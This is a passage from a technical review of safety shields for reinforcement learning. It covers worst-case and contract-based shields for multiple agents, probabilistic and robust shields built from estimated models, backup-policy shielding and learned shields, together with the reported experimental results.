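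In the first row, agent 1's shield can allow only actions that are safe whatever agent 2 does. It blocks 1 because agent 2 might also play 1. Agent 2's shield blocks 1 for the same reason, so both masks contain only 0, and the team loses its best joint action, (1, 0). If agent 2 promises always to play 0, agent 1's shield can allow both 0 and 1. The team then regains (1, 0), and the only safe joint action it gives up is (0, 1).

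A single shield allows all three safe joint actions, but it has to control every agent. If some agents are not under its control, the designer has to make one of the other three assumptions about them.

### Others may do anything

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues allow an action only if it leads to the winning region "no matter what the next observation is". An agent outside the shield helps determine that observation, so the calculation treats it as an opponent trying to cause an accident.

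*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* applies this to grid worlds with other moving agents. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that the protected agents can ensure from state s, however the others play. The risk of action a in state s is then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In one task, an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 1 if a patrolling opponent catches it, and loses 0.01 at every step. The opponent actually follows a fixed route. The model from which the software computes the shield ignores the route and lets the opponent choose any of its moves at any time. With a risk threshold of 0, the shield therefore protects the agent even if the opponent abandons its route and starts to hunt.

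In exchange, the shield may block paths that the real opponent never threatens. In this task, the shielded agent still had enough freedom to learn to reach its goal. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares it only with an unshielded agent, not with one whose shield is built for the opponent's actual route, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the worst-case assumption reduces performance.

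Sometimes no shield exists under this assumption. In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, agents lay paths across a grid, and each must keep its reserved route clear until it has connected to its target. A teammate can step onto the route, and the owner has no move that would force it off, so no mask on the owner alone can satisfy the specification.

### Others follow a known model

If the designer knows how likely the other agents are to take each action, the shield can treat them as a source of randomness, like wind or a slippery floor. The shield then limits the risk instead of eliminating it. In the second row of the table, a shield with a risk threshold of 0.1 lets agent 1 play 1 in every round, and the risk adds up over the rounds.

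Such a model is hard to justify for agents that are still learning. Suppose each agent's shield assumes that the other agent plays 1 only 5% of the time, and therefore allows its own agent to play 1. Each shield would be correct if its model were true, but both agents may learn to play 1 in every round, which would make both models false.

A safer option is to model what the other agents can do and ignore how often they do it. Brorholt and colleagues do this in a line of ten cars where no agent controls the front one. Each second, the front car picks an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared at random. Above 10 metres per second, for example, it brakes half the time. The shield of the car behind treats all three choices as possible, however likely each one is, so it would still work if the probabilities were quite different but the front car's limits stayed the same.

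### Promises in a fixed order

Each of the other nine cars controls its own acceleration and sees only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two. It must keep this gap above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and no longer respond to their controls.

No shield can guarantee this for a car in the middle of the line if the other cars may do anything. The car behind might run into it and disable it, and the car ahead could then reverse into it or drive out of range. Letting the middle car see the one behind would not help, because it still couldn't prevent the collision.

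The last car in a line has no car behind it, so its shield assumes nothing about the other cars. The shield of the car in front can then assume that the last car will never hit it, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues generalize this with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique from software verification. The designer numbers the agents from 1 to n, starting with the last car in this example, and gives each agent a safety property φᵢ, such that all the properties together imply the global specification. The designer then computes agent i's shield in a model that leaves out all behaviour that violates φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁.

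To exclude that behaviour, the rule uses the most permissive shield for the earlier promises. The earlier agents' actual shields may be stricter but can't allow anything more, so a shield that handles everything the most permissive one allows will also handle whatever they allow.

An agent may rely only on promises from agents earlier in the order. Without this restriction, two shields could each rely on the other to prevent a bad outcome, and neither would prevent it. Suppose each agent in the (1, 1) game promises that the two will never both play 1, and relies on the same promise from the other. Agent 1's shield allows 1 because agent 2 is supposed to prevent the bad outcome, and agent 2's shield allows 1 for the same reason. Each calculation is correct given its assumption, but together the shields permit (1, 1). If agent 2 comes first in the order, it cannot rely on agent 1, so it has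 to promise to play 0, and agent 1 is then free to play 1.

The method greatly reduces computation. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a centralized shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralized shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield works for all nine cars.

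The fixed order also helps with training. The promises make each car independent of the cars behind it, which could affect it only by hitting it. Brorholt and colleagues can therefore train the agents one after another, starting with those that depend on no other agent. They call this *cascading learning*. The cars are trained from front to back, whereas the promises run from back to front. Agents that have finished training use their final policies, and those that have not yet started act at random. Each agent thus sees the same behaviour in training as after deployment, which removes the non-stationarity that usually arises when several agents learn at once. If each agent finds its best policy and that policy is unique, replacing any of the policies raises some agent's cost. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimises only its own.

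In the experiments with ten cars, the cost was the sum of the gaps over a 100-second episode, so shorter gaps were better. The results were:

- Shielded agents that chose at random had an average cost of 71,871.
- A shielded central policy that controlled all nine cars was only slightly better, even with more training.
- Shielded agents trained in sequence reached 26,435, or a gap of about 29 metres per car.
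- MAPPO, a widely used method for training several agents together, ran without a shield and with a penalty of 1,600 for each unsafe step. Its costs often exceeded 100,000, mostly because of these penalties. Its best policy reached 16,854 by driving very close together and accepting the risk of a crash.

None of the shielded agents violated the specification. The advantage over the central policy is informative because both used the same learning algorithm and the same total number of episodes. MAPPO is a different algorithm, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the shield.

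The second experiment used a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, each controlled by an agent that opens and closes the inflow pipes but cannot stop the outflow. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply consumers may not run dry. The agent for one of these two can't guarantee this alone, because the tank's outside supplier can't meet the highest possible demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every agent to guarantee that its tank won't run dry, although the specification requires this for only two tanks. Computing the shields took less than a second. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central policy and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

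Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and call finding them an art. For the line of cars, the promises follow directly from the specification, but the plant needed extra ones.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some groups of agents have no suitable order. Suppose four agents fill a two-by-two grid, each can stay or move clockwise, and a collision disables the agents involved. Each agent can move safely only if the one ahead of it also moves, so the dependence is circular. The first agent in any order can't rely on the others, so it has to stay. This forces the rest to stay too, even though all four could safely move together for ever.

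Adalat and colleagues check all the promises at once. Their *contract* consists of one promise per agent, written in linear temporal logic, and together the promises must imply the global specification. The software turns each promise into an automaton that reaches an error state when the agent breaks the promise. It then combines these automata with the model of the environment, so each combined state x includes both the environment's state and the status of every promise.

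The next step is to compute a winning region. The basic unit is an *action rectangle*, R₁ × … × Rₙ, which contains every combination of actions from the agents' individual sets Rᵢ, none of which may be empty. Let Post(x, a) again be the set of states that can follow joint action a. The calculation starts with all combined states, W₀, and repeats

The set Wₖ₊₁ contains exactly the states x in which nobody has broken a promise and for which some rectangle R of joint actions satisfies Post(x, a) ⊆ Wₖ for every a in R.

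If the initial state is in the region that remains, the contract is *certified*. In each state of the region, the software picks one such rectangle, preferring those that leave the agents the most actions. Agent i's mask is the set Rᵢ. To use the mask without messages, the agent must work out Rᵢ from its observations.

This avoids the faulty reasoning in the (1, 1) game because the calculation tests every combination that the masks permit, even those that another agent is expected to prevent. The rectangle {0, 1} × {0, 1} contains (1, 1), so it fails. The rectangle {0, 1} × {0}, which corresponds to agent 2's promise, passes. On the full two-by-two grid, the rectangle in which every agent may only move clockwise also passes, because it leads to another full grid with no collision.

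The safety proof uses the same induction as for a centralized shield, except that the region also excludes every state in which an agent has broken a promise. Each promise holds at the next step because all of them hold at the current step, so the circular dependence between promises does not invalidate the proof.

This generality makes the calculation as large as a centralized shield's. A single joint action also counts as a rectangle, so the region contains exactly the states that a centralized shield for the same promises would keep, and the calculation covers the same joint states. Adalat and colleagues' tasks have two or three controlled agents. Their version of the line of cars has two controlled cars, with speeds of up to 2 metres per second and gaps of up to 20 metres, whereas Brorholt and colleagues use ordered promises to handle nine controlled cars at realistic speeds.

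### Which contract to use

Whether the agents can still reach the best safe result depends on the contract. If (1, 0) is best, the promise that agent 2 always plays 0 allows it, but the promise that agent 1 always plays 0 rules it out. Adalat and colleagues prove that the agents can still reach the best safe result if at least one certified contract permits every action that an optimal safe joint policy takes in the states it reaches. This policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. A finite cooperative game has an optimal joint policy of this form if the agents see the full state.

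A contract that permits exactly the optimal action in each state would always satisfy the condition, but the designer would already need to know the optimal policy to write it. The software searches a limited number of short formulas, which may not include the best contract. The theorem also does not guarantee that the learning algorithm will find the optimal policy within the contract.

During training, a *bandit* algorithm chooses among the certified contracts. It tries each one for a block of five or ten episodes, records the team's average return, and then repeatedly picks the contract C with the highest value of

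average(C) + β √( log(1 + N) / n(C) ),

where n(C) is the number of blocks run under C, N is the total number of blocks, and β sets how strongly the algorithm favours contracts it has rarely tried. Older results count less, because the agents improve as they train. The algorithm has no guarantee of settling on the best contract.

All agents have to switch contracts together, and only between episodes. If agent 2 switched to relying on agent 1's promise while agent 1 still relied on agent 2's, both could play 1. If they switched together in the middle of an episode, an agent might be in a state that the new contract's shield does not cover.

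Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants on six tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. Two of the variants used contracts. The table shows how many contracts the search considered and certified, and whether a shield exists that assumes nothing about the other agents:

| Task | What must not happen | Considered | Certified | Shield without promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
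| Line of cars | A gap becomes too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Trains on a single track | Trains block each other for good | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Foraging | An agent tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Laying paths | An agent blocks another's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Warehouse robots | An empty robot blocks one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | no |
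| Pressure plates | A runner loses its way back | 2 | 1 | no |

In the three tasks where ordinary shields exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary shields, and came close to the reward of a shielded central controller.

A shield can permit more when the other agents make promises, as the pressure-plate task shows. Two doors stand between a runner and its goal, and each door opens only while another agent, the holder, stands on a plate. The specification requires the runner to have a way back whenever it is in or past a door, until somebody reaches the goal. If the holders may do anything, one could step off its plate as soon as the runner has passed, leaving it no way back. Adalat and colleagues' comparison shield therefore forbids the runner to enter the doors, so it never gets to the other side. In the certified contract, each holder promises not to abandon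 its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner may go through. An ordered proof should also work here, because a holder can stay on its plate whatever the runner does.

The evidence for the bandit is weaker than that for contracts. Few of the contracts that Adalat and colleagues retained required more than the global specification: two in the train task, one in each of four other tasks, and none in the warehouse task. The pressure-plate task had only one certified contract, so the bandit had no alternatives to choose from.

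### When an assumption is false

In the (1, 1) game, suppose a newcomer without a shield replaces agent 2 and plays 1. If agent 1 has a worst-case mask, it plays 0 and the outcome is safe. If it relies on the old promise, it may play 1, which leads to the unsafe outcome the shields were meant to prevent. In the pressure-plate task, the door shuts behind the runner if a human holder walks away or a robot holder breaks down, and the runner cannot reopen it.

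The proof for contracts requires every joint action to stay within the masks. A single action outside them can take the agents out of the winning region. Adalat and colleagues define the masks only inside that region, so even the agents that stayed within their masks may then have no mask to follow.

With ordered promises, the damage is more limited. If the fifth of the nine controlled cars, counted from the back, loses its shield, the four behind it keep their guarantees as long as the faulty car stays within the speeds and accelerations the model allows, because each of their shields relies only on cars behind it. The four controlled cars ahead lose their guarantees. The sixth relied on the fifth not to hit it, and the seventh relied on a promise that the sixth may no longer be able to keep.

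The same problem arose earlier in research on social laws. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* describes *k-robustness*, a measure from earlier work on social norms that counts how many agents can break the rules before a system stops working. By that measure, worst-case masks in the (1, 1) game tolerate one rule-breaker, but the contract in which agent 2 promises to play 0 fails if agent 2 breaks its promise. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that a designer who controls only some agents should program them to punish rule-breakers, so that agents no longer gain by breaking rules. Punishment can deter agents that seek their own advantage, but not a robot that breaks rules because its motor is faulty.

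*Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (Butler and Paré, 2024) calculates how much non-compliance an agent can withstand when agents can vary how much they contribute to each other's safety. Neighbours negotiate how much each will do for the other. A neighbour that does less than it committed to creates a shortfall, which another neighbour's surplus can offset. The largest total shortfall an agent can absorb depends on its own state, its neighbours' states and how they influence each other. The (1, 1) game has no such margin because agent 2 either keeps its promise or breaks it completely.

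Agents can also adjust their assumptions to what they observe. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives each neighbour a trust score based on its behaviour and relaxes or tightens the safety condition accordingly. The score is continuous because it is hard to tell a hostile neighbour from one that merely ignores the others. But a neighbour with a good record can still violate the assumptions about it at the next step. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead monitors the environment for violations of the shield's assumptions, then repairs the specification and computes a new shield. This helps if the first violation is not yet an accident, as when a car brakes harder than the model allows while the gap is still large. In the (1, 1) game, the first violation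 may already be an accident.

### Tests with mixed populations

Road traffic is the obvious place where shielded agents will meet others. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a filter that predicts how close vehicles would come if they all braked to a standstill along their routes. The filter limits how fast this distance may shrink, and changes each vehicle's chosen action as little as possible to stay within that limit. The two vehicles in each pair share responsibility for meeting the limit, so each can calculate its own part after a single broadcast of positions, speeds and routes. The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. If one vehicle does not do its part, the other's part does not guarantee the distance.

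Xu and colleagues also evaluated their vehicles using recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout. The median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers', and there were no collisions. The proof could not explain an absence of collisions with human drivers, because they don't broadcast their routes and haven't agreed to a share of the responsibility.

A shield can use a simpler check when the other drivers have made no commitments about how they will behave. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes automated vehicles that change lanes to join a platoon, a closely spaced line of vehicles. Before a vehicle carries out a manoeuvre, a shield checks the time to collision with the vehicles in front and behind, which is the time until the vehicles would meet if they kept their current speeds. With the shield,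 fewer than one attempt in a thousand ended in a collision, and most attempts that would have ended in one were abandoned instead. Even in dense traffic, vehicles trained with PPO joined successfully in at least 96.8% of attempts. The check does not guarantee safety, because it assumes constant speeds and a driver may brake suddenly.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of shielded agents in a group of five from none to all. Their shields multiply the probability of each action by the probability that it is safe and rescale the results, rather than blocking actions. If a policy chooses equally between two actions that are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the shielded policy picks the riskier one 18% of the time. "Safe" here means compliant with a norm of cooperation, so the experiment tests whether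 good behaviour spreads rather than whether accidents happen.

In one game, each of five agents decides whether to pay into a common pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among them. The shielded agents always paid. Cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents, partly because three shielded agents guarantee a cooperation rate of at least 60%. The effect was stronger when all agents shared the parameters of their neural networks, so the unshielded agents learned from the shielded ones. Sharing parameters also strengthened the effect in a game where agents can hunt a stag together or gather plants alone. With fully shared networks, shielding two of the five agents was enough to do significantly better than with the other training methods, but the agents also incurred the most penalties for hunting a stag alone.

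Shared networks are possible only if one operator trains all the agents. A human or another maker's agent would not learn this way, and the shielded agents may then lose by cooperating. Suppose each of the five agents in the first game has 1 unit and the pot grows by a factor of 2.5. If only one agent pays in, it gets back 0.5, while the other four end up with 1.5 each. The average rises from 1 to 1.3, but the shielded agent loses half its money.

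## Shields built from uncertain, learned or missing models

A shield that controls every agent doesn't depend on promises from others, but it still depends on its model of the environment. Some designers have an incomplete model, some know what can happen but not how often, and some have no model.

### What the model must contain

A shield's model must include every transition that matters for safety but can leave out almost everything else. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of PAC-MAN, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The dots determine the score but don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. A full model needs a separate state for every combination of collected and uncollected dots, or about 10⁵⁰ states for one maze. Leaving out the dots reduces this to about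 10¹².

Modelling transitions that never happen only makes the shield more cautious, as in the corridor, but omitting one that does happen can lead to an accident. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model's graph, which lists the states that can follow each state, differs from the real one.

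The braking vehicle shows how one missing transition breaks the safety proof. At distance 4 and speed 2, its shield lets it keep its speed, which takes it to distance 2. There the shield allows only braking to speed 1, which takes it to distance 1, where it can stop. If the brake occasionally has no effect and the model omits this, the vehicle can brake as required at distance 2, keep its speed of 2 and hit the obstacle. The proof assumed that allowed actions lead only to states in the winning region, which is false in this case.

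Adding the transition repairs the proof but makes the shield useless. In the worst case, the brake fails at every step until the vehicle crashes, so the calculation deletes every state in which the vehicle is moving, and the new shield never lets the vehicle start.

Such omissions are easy to make. Melcer and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they wrote several versions of their abstractions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones, even though their environments were only small grids and a pair of particles. They warn against relying too heavily on an abstraction, and note that their method of splitting a shield can't correct an inaccurate centralized shield.

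### Thresholds for risk

If the brake fails once in a thousand attempts, most designers would accept some risk and let the vehicle drive. The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues does this with a relative threshold. Let risk(s, a) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. The shield allows a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min over b of risk(s, b),

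where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks up to twice the minimum, so it blocks only the third.

Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has an allowed action, even where every option is dangerous. But where a risk-free action exists, the rule blocks every action with any risk unless δ is 0. The fixed limit ε described by Könighofer and colleagues allows small risks everywhere, but needs a fallback in states where no action meets it.

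Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting how often they moved in each direction in small mazes, given the player's approximate position. The team calculated risks over only the next ten steps, partly because errors in the learned ghost models accumulate over longer horizons.

During 300 training episodes with one ghost, a shielded learner won 84% of its games and an unshielded one won 4%. With two ghosts, the win rates were 40% and 4%, and with three they were 7% and 1%. Neither learner won any games against four ghosts, though the shielded one still scored much higher. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

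A shield with a short horizon can fail more badly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but at each step the agent may slip into an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, none were, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

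### How small risks add up

Even with a long enough horizon, the risks that a threshold permits can add up over a run, as in Könighofer and colleagues' example. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose an action with an accident risk of 0.1 or one without risk. In the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. The safest policy has a total risk of 0.1, and the riskiest has 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

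If the designer wants a total risk of at most 0.2, the agent can take one of the two optional risks, which brings the total to 0.19, but not both. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because each raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.19 when considered separately. To enforce the limit, the shield has to track whether the agent has already taken one of them.

Memory solves this example, but not all of them. Suppose chance sends an agent to room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has a safe door and a door that leads to an accident. The total risk of an accident must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would choose the dangerous door in only one of the rooms satisfies the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to have an accident. When the agent reaches for the dangerous door in room A, the shield cannot tell what the agent would have done in room B.

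Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield of this kind can both enforce a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe policy unchanged. When the limit is 0, one shield does both. If the designer allows some risk, someone has to decide where the agent may take it, much as the designer of a social law has to decide who gives way.

Heck and colleagues propose several ways to decide. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. In the example, it allows the dangerous door in both rooms, so the agent can have an accident with probability 1 even though the limit is 0.5. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other paths and blocks both dangerous doors.

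A third shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the actions the agent attempted if the worst combination of allowed actions would still stay within the limit. If the agent first tries the dangerous door in room A, the shield allows that door from the next episode on and keeps blocking the one in room B. The order of the attempts therefore determines what the agent may do. Updating the shield between episodes preserves the guarantee, but updating it during one can allow an unsafe policy.

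In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A variant of the δ-shield that compares differences in risk instead of ratios blocked none of this agent's actions, so it failed to keep the risk within limits of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2. The shield that grows between episodes met all three limits, with measured risks of 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062, and allowed 79% to 87% of the agent's actions.

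### Probabilities estimated from samples

All of these calculations need the true transition probabilities, which designers usually have to estimate. Suppose an agent takes an action 20 times without an accident. A shield that estimates risk from the observed accident rate would put it at 0 and treat the action as harmless, but an action with a risk of 0.1 would also go 20 uses without an accident 12% of the time.

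*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. At a confidence level of 95%, the interval runs from 0 to 0.168 after 20 trials without an accident, and from 0 to 0.0037 after 1,000. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals.

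The confidence level must cover all the intervals together. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence that every interval contains the true value, each interval may miss it with a probability of 0.00005. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the upper end of the interval is then 0.0105, compared with 0.0037 for a single 95% interval. Higher confidence makes the shield more cautious unless the designer collects more data.

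The confidence level is separate from the permitted risk. With a permitted risk of 10% and a confidence of 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that the samples produce a shield under which every policy has a violation probability of at most 10%. Otherwise, the true probabilities may lie outside the intervals, and the theorem does not bound the violation probability.

The shield enforces the total limit by means of a *violation budget* y, which is the probability of a violation that it still permits from the current state onwards. For each action, the agent also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The assignment is valid if the worst-case average does not exceed the current budget,

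max over P of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where P ranges over all the probabilities consistent with the intervals. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, and a state in which a violation has occurred counts as 1.

Suppose the agent in the three-state example starts with a budget of 0.2 and the probabilities are known exactly. If it takes the first optional risk, the budget b for the next state must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.2, so b is at most 0.111. The second optional risk needs a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. An agent that skips the first risk keeps its budget of 0.2 and may take the second.

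In the example with two rooms, an agent with a risk budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, or the reverse. Either way, it commits before the room is drawn at random. The shield can therefore avoid the conflict that Heck and colleagues identified. Their shields use only the agent's choices on the path it takes, whereas here the agent also declares how much risk it reserves for the other paths.

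Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two results about this shield:

- It is *sound*. Every policy that follows it keeps the probability of a violation within the limit, for all probabilities in the intervals, and the agent never runs out of allowed choices.
- It is *optimal*. For every policy that is safe for all those probabilities, the shield allows one that earns at least as much, apart from a small loss if the calculated risks are only approximate. This result also requires that the shield's simplified record of a run is enough to reconstruct the run exactly, which is always true if the shield observes the full state.

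If the intervals contain the true probabilities, a shield that is sound for the intervals is also sound in the real environment, however few samples there are. The loss of reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks as more samples narrow the intervals.

The samples cannot show that a transition is impossible. A brake that has worked a million times might still fail once in ten million uses. The designer must therefore either know the graph or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.01 and an action has the same result 368 times in a row, the designer can rule out any other result for that action with 95% confidence. If the brake fails once in a thousand uses, the assumption is false and the shield may omit the failure, as in the braking example.

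Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two variants of each of three tasks, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The shield met the required safety level, while one built on simple estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. They measured safety over 15 evaluation episodes at a time in three runs, which is too few to detect small shortfalls, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

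The tests involve a single learner, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games between several agents for future work. Such games would require much more sampling, because the number of joint actions to sample in every state grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Updating the shield during training

Collecting thousands of samples of every action is practical in a simulator, but on a real robot it requires performing the dangerous actions too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes a shield from a fixed set of recorded data. The shield applies a threshold to each decision and does not account for the risk already taken, so small risks can add up again.

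Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive method estimates the probabilities while the agent learns. It assumes the graph is known, and recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first the intervals are so wide that every action looks unsafe, and the shield falls back on the actions that look least dangerous. The shield can't distinguish an action with a known high risk from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show the second to be safe.

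One remedy is to assume the best probabilities in each interval instead of the worst. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Brorholt and colleagues also let the agent pick at random among all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps, so their method does not guarantee safety during training.

In most tasks, agents trained with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield had the true probabilities. In one task, the agent has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy got a reward of 30.4 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that had the true probabilities, it got 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in 4% but got only 8.3.

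Each update also changes the agent's environment, because it may remove some available actions and add others. In three of the five tasks, the reward dropped at the first update and recovered as the agent adapted. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward in two of these tasks, from 5.3 to −10.7 in one of them, and raised it in the third. Convergence proofs that assume a fixed shield do not cover these runs.

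### Keeping a backup policy in reserve

Even a designer who knows the dynamics exactly may be unable to compute a winning region, because several robots with continuous positions and speeds have too many states. *Model predictive shielding* avoids the computation by checking only the state the agents are about to enter. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) adapted it to several agents.

The method needs a *backup policy* that brings the agents to a state where they can stay safe forever. For ground robots, the backup policy is to brake as hard as possible and then stand still. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy leads from it to such a safe state without a collision. The shield checks this by simulating the backup policy, for up to 120 steps in the experiments.

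For the braking vehicle at distance 3 and speed 2, the simulation ends in a crash if the vehicle keeps its speed, so the shield makes it brake, as a shield computed from the winning region would. In general, this check is stricter than one based on the winning region, because it considers only one way to escape. For example, it treats a state as unsafe if a robot could avoid a crash there by swerving but not by braking.

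With several agents, the simplest rule is to switch everybody to the backup policy whenever one agent is in danger. MAMPS switches as few as it can find by a quick search:

1. Simulate one step in which every agent follows its learned policy, then the backup policy from there.
2. If some agents can't recover, switch those agents to the backup policy and simulate again.
3. Repeat until the next state is recoverable for everybody. If an attempt fails without identifying any new agent to switch, switch all of them.

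The search has to repeat because a robot that brakes for an obstacle may get in the way of the robot behind it. For four agents, it simulates at most five of the 16 possible combinations of learned and backup policies. It may switch more agents to their backup policies than necessary.

The proof is again by induction. If the current state is recoverable, switching every agent to the backup policy leads to another recoverable state, so the search always ends with a safe choice. The agents must start at rest or in another recoverable state, and one controller must direct all of them. Their movements must also be deterministic, and the simulation must predict them exactly. The proof places no condition on the learned policies, so it covers badly trained ones too.

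Zhang and colleagues tested three and four agents with three or four obstacles, running 500 episodes for each setting. With MAMPS, no agents collided. With four agents and four obstacles, unshielded agents stayed safe less than half the time, although their training had penalised collisions. Shielded agents reached their goals almost as often as unshielded ones when there were three agents, but much less often when there were four, probably because they met each other more often and had to brake. Agents were also safe under the rule that stops everybody, but in many cases they reached their goals about a tenth as often as with MAMPS.

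### Learning a shield from violations

An agent without a model or a specification can still learn which actions are unsafe if it receives a signal after each violation. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) trains a shield from these signals alongside the policies. The agents cooperate and observe the full state but choose their actions separately, so each needs its own mask.

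For each agent i, a neural network gives every action a safety score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the mask allows actions that score above 0.5. The masks must be Cartesian, so that any combination of allowed actions is safe. Melcer and colleagues express this requirement as the *individual-global-safe principle*, under which, for every joint action, at least one agent's score is no higher than the joint score F(s, a). If an unsafe joint action has a joint score of 0, at least one agent's score for its own action is also 0, and that agent's mask blocks it.

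They build the principle into the formula for the joint score,

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min over i of Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ),

where D is another learned function of the whole joint action. The joint score can never fall below the lowest individual score, so the principle holds whatever numbers the networks produce. Training adjusts F towards 1 for joint actions that turned out safe and towards almost 0 for those that caused a violation.

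The game in which only (1, 1) is unsafe shows why the formula needs D. Suppose agent 1 gives both of its actions a score of 1, and agent 2 gives action 0 a score of 1 and action 1 a score of 0. The lowest individual score is then correct for every combination except (0, 1), which is safe but gets a 0. D corrects this joint score to 1 without changing the masks. Without D, no individual scores could fit all four combinations, because both agents would have to give action 1 a high score for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to count as safe, and (1, 1) would then count as safe too.

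D could also make the joint score correct by itself, and training would then do little to make the individual networks allow more than one action each. An extra term in the training objective discourages this.

Each agent's scores are divided by its highest score, so its best action always scores 1 and the mask is never empty. This meets the reasonableness requirement for social laws by construction. But an allowed action may still be unsafe. If every joint action in a state leads to a violation, the formula still gives at least one of them a score of 1, and training cannot correct it. The method therefore works only if every state has a safe joint action, and the state with the vehicle at distance 1 and speed 2 has none. Melcer and colleagues suggest also treating actions that lead to such states as unsafe, but have not tested this.

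The changing shield can also destabilise learning. MAPPO, the policy-gradient method Melcer and colleagues use, keeps raising the score of an action that works well. After long training, they saw a favoured action become about 10²⁰⁰ times more likely than the next one. If the shield then masks that action as unsafe, the rescaled policy relies on actions whose probability had been practically zero. The resulting updates are so large that they cause numerical errors.

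The usual remedy, a bonus for policies that spread their choices across actions, doesn't fully prevent the problem. A policy that divides its choices between two actions can earn a large bonus while giving all other actions negligible probabilities, and the shield may mask those two actions. Melcer and colleagues instead prevent updates from pushing an action's policy score more than 20 above the lowest score or more than 20 below the highest. A gap of 20 makes one action about 485 million times as likely as another, a ratio that a computer can handle easily. They also move the policy scores of masked actions towards that of the least likely allowed action.

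They tested the method on the ISR grid map and in two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare soup in a small space, with ten trials of each setting. In all three environments, violations per episode fell to zero by the end of training. Agents with the learned shield did collide earlier in training, since the shield learns from collisions.

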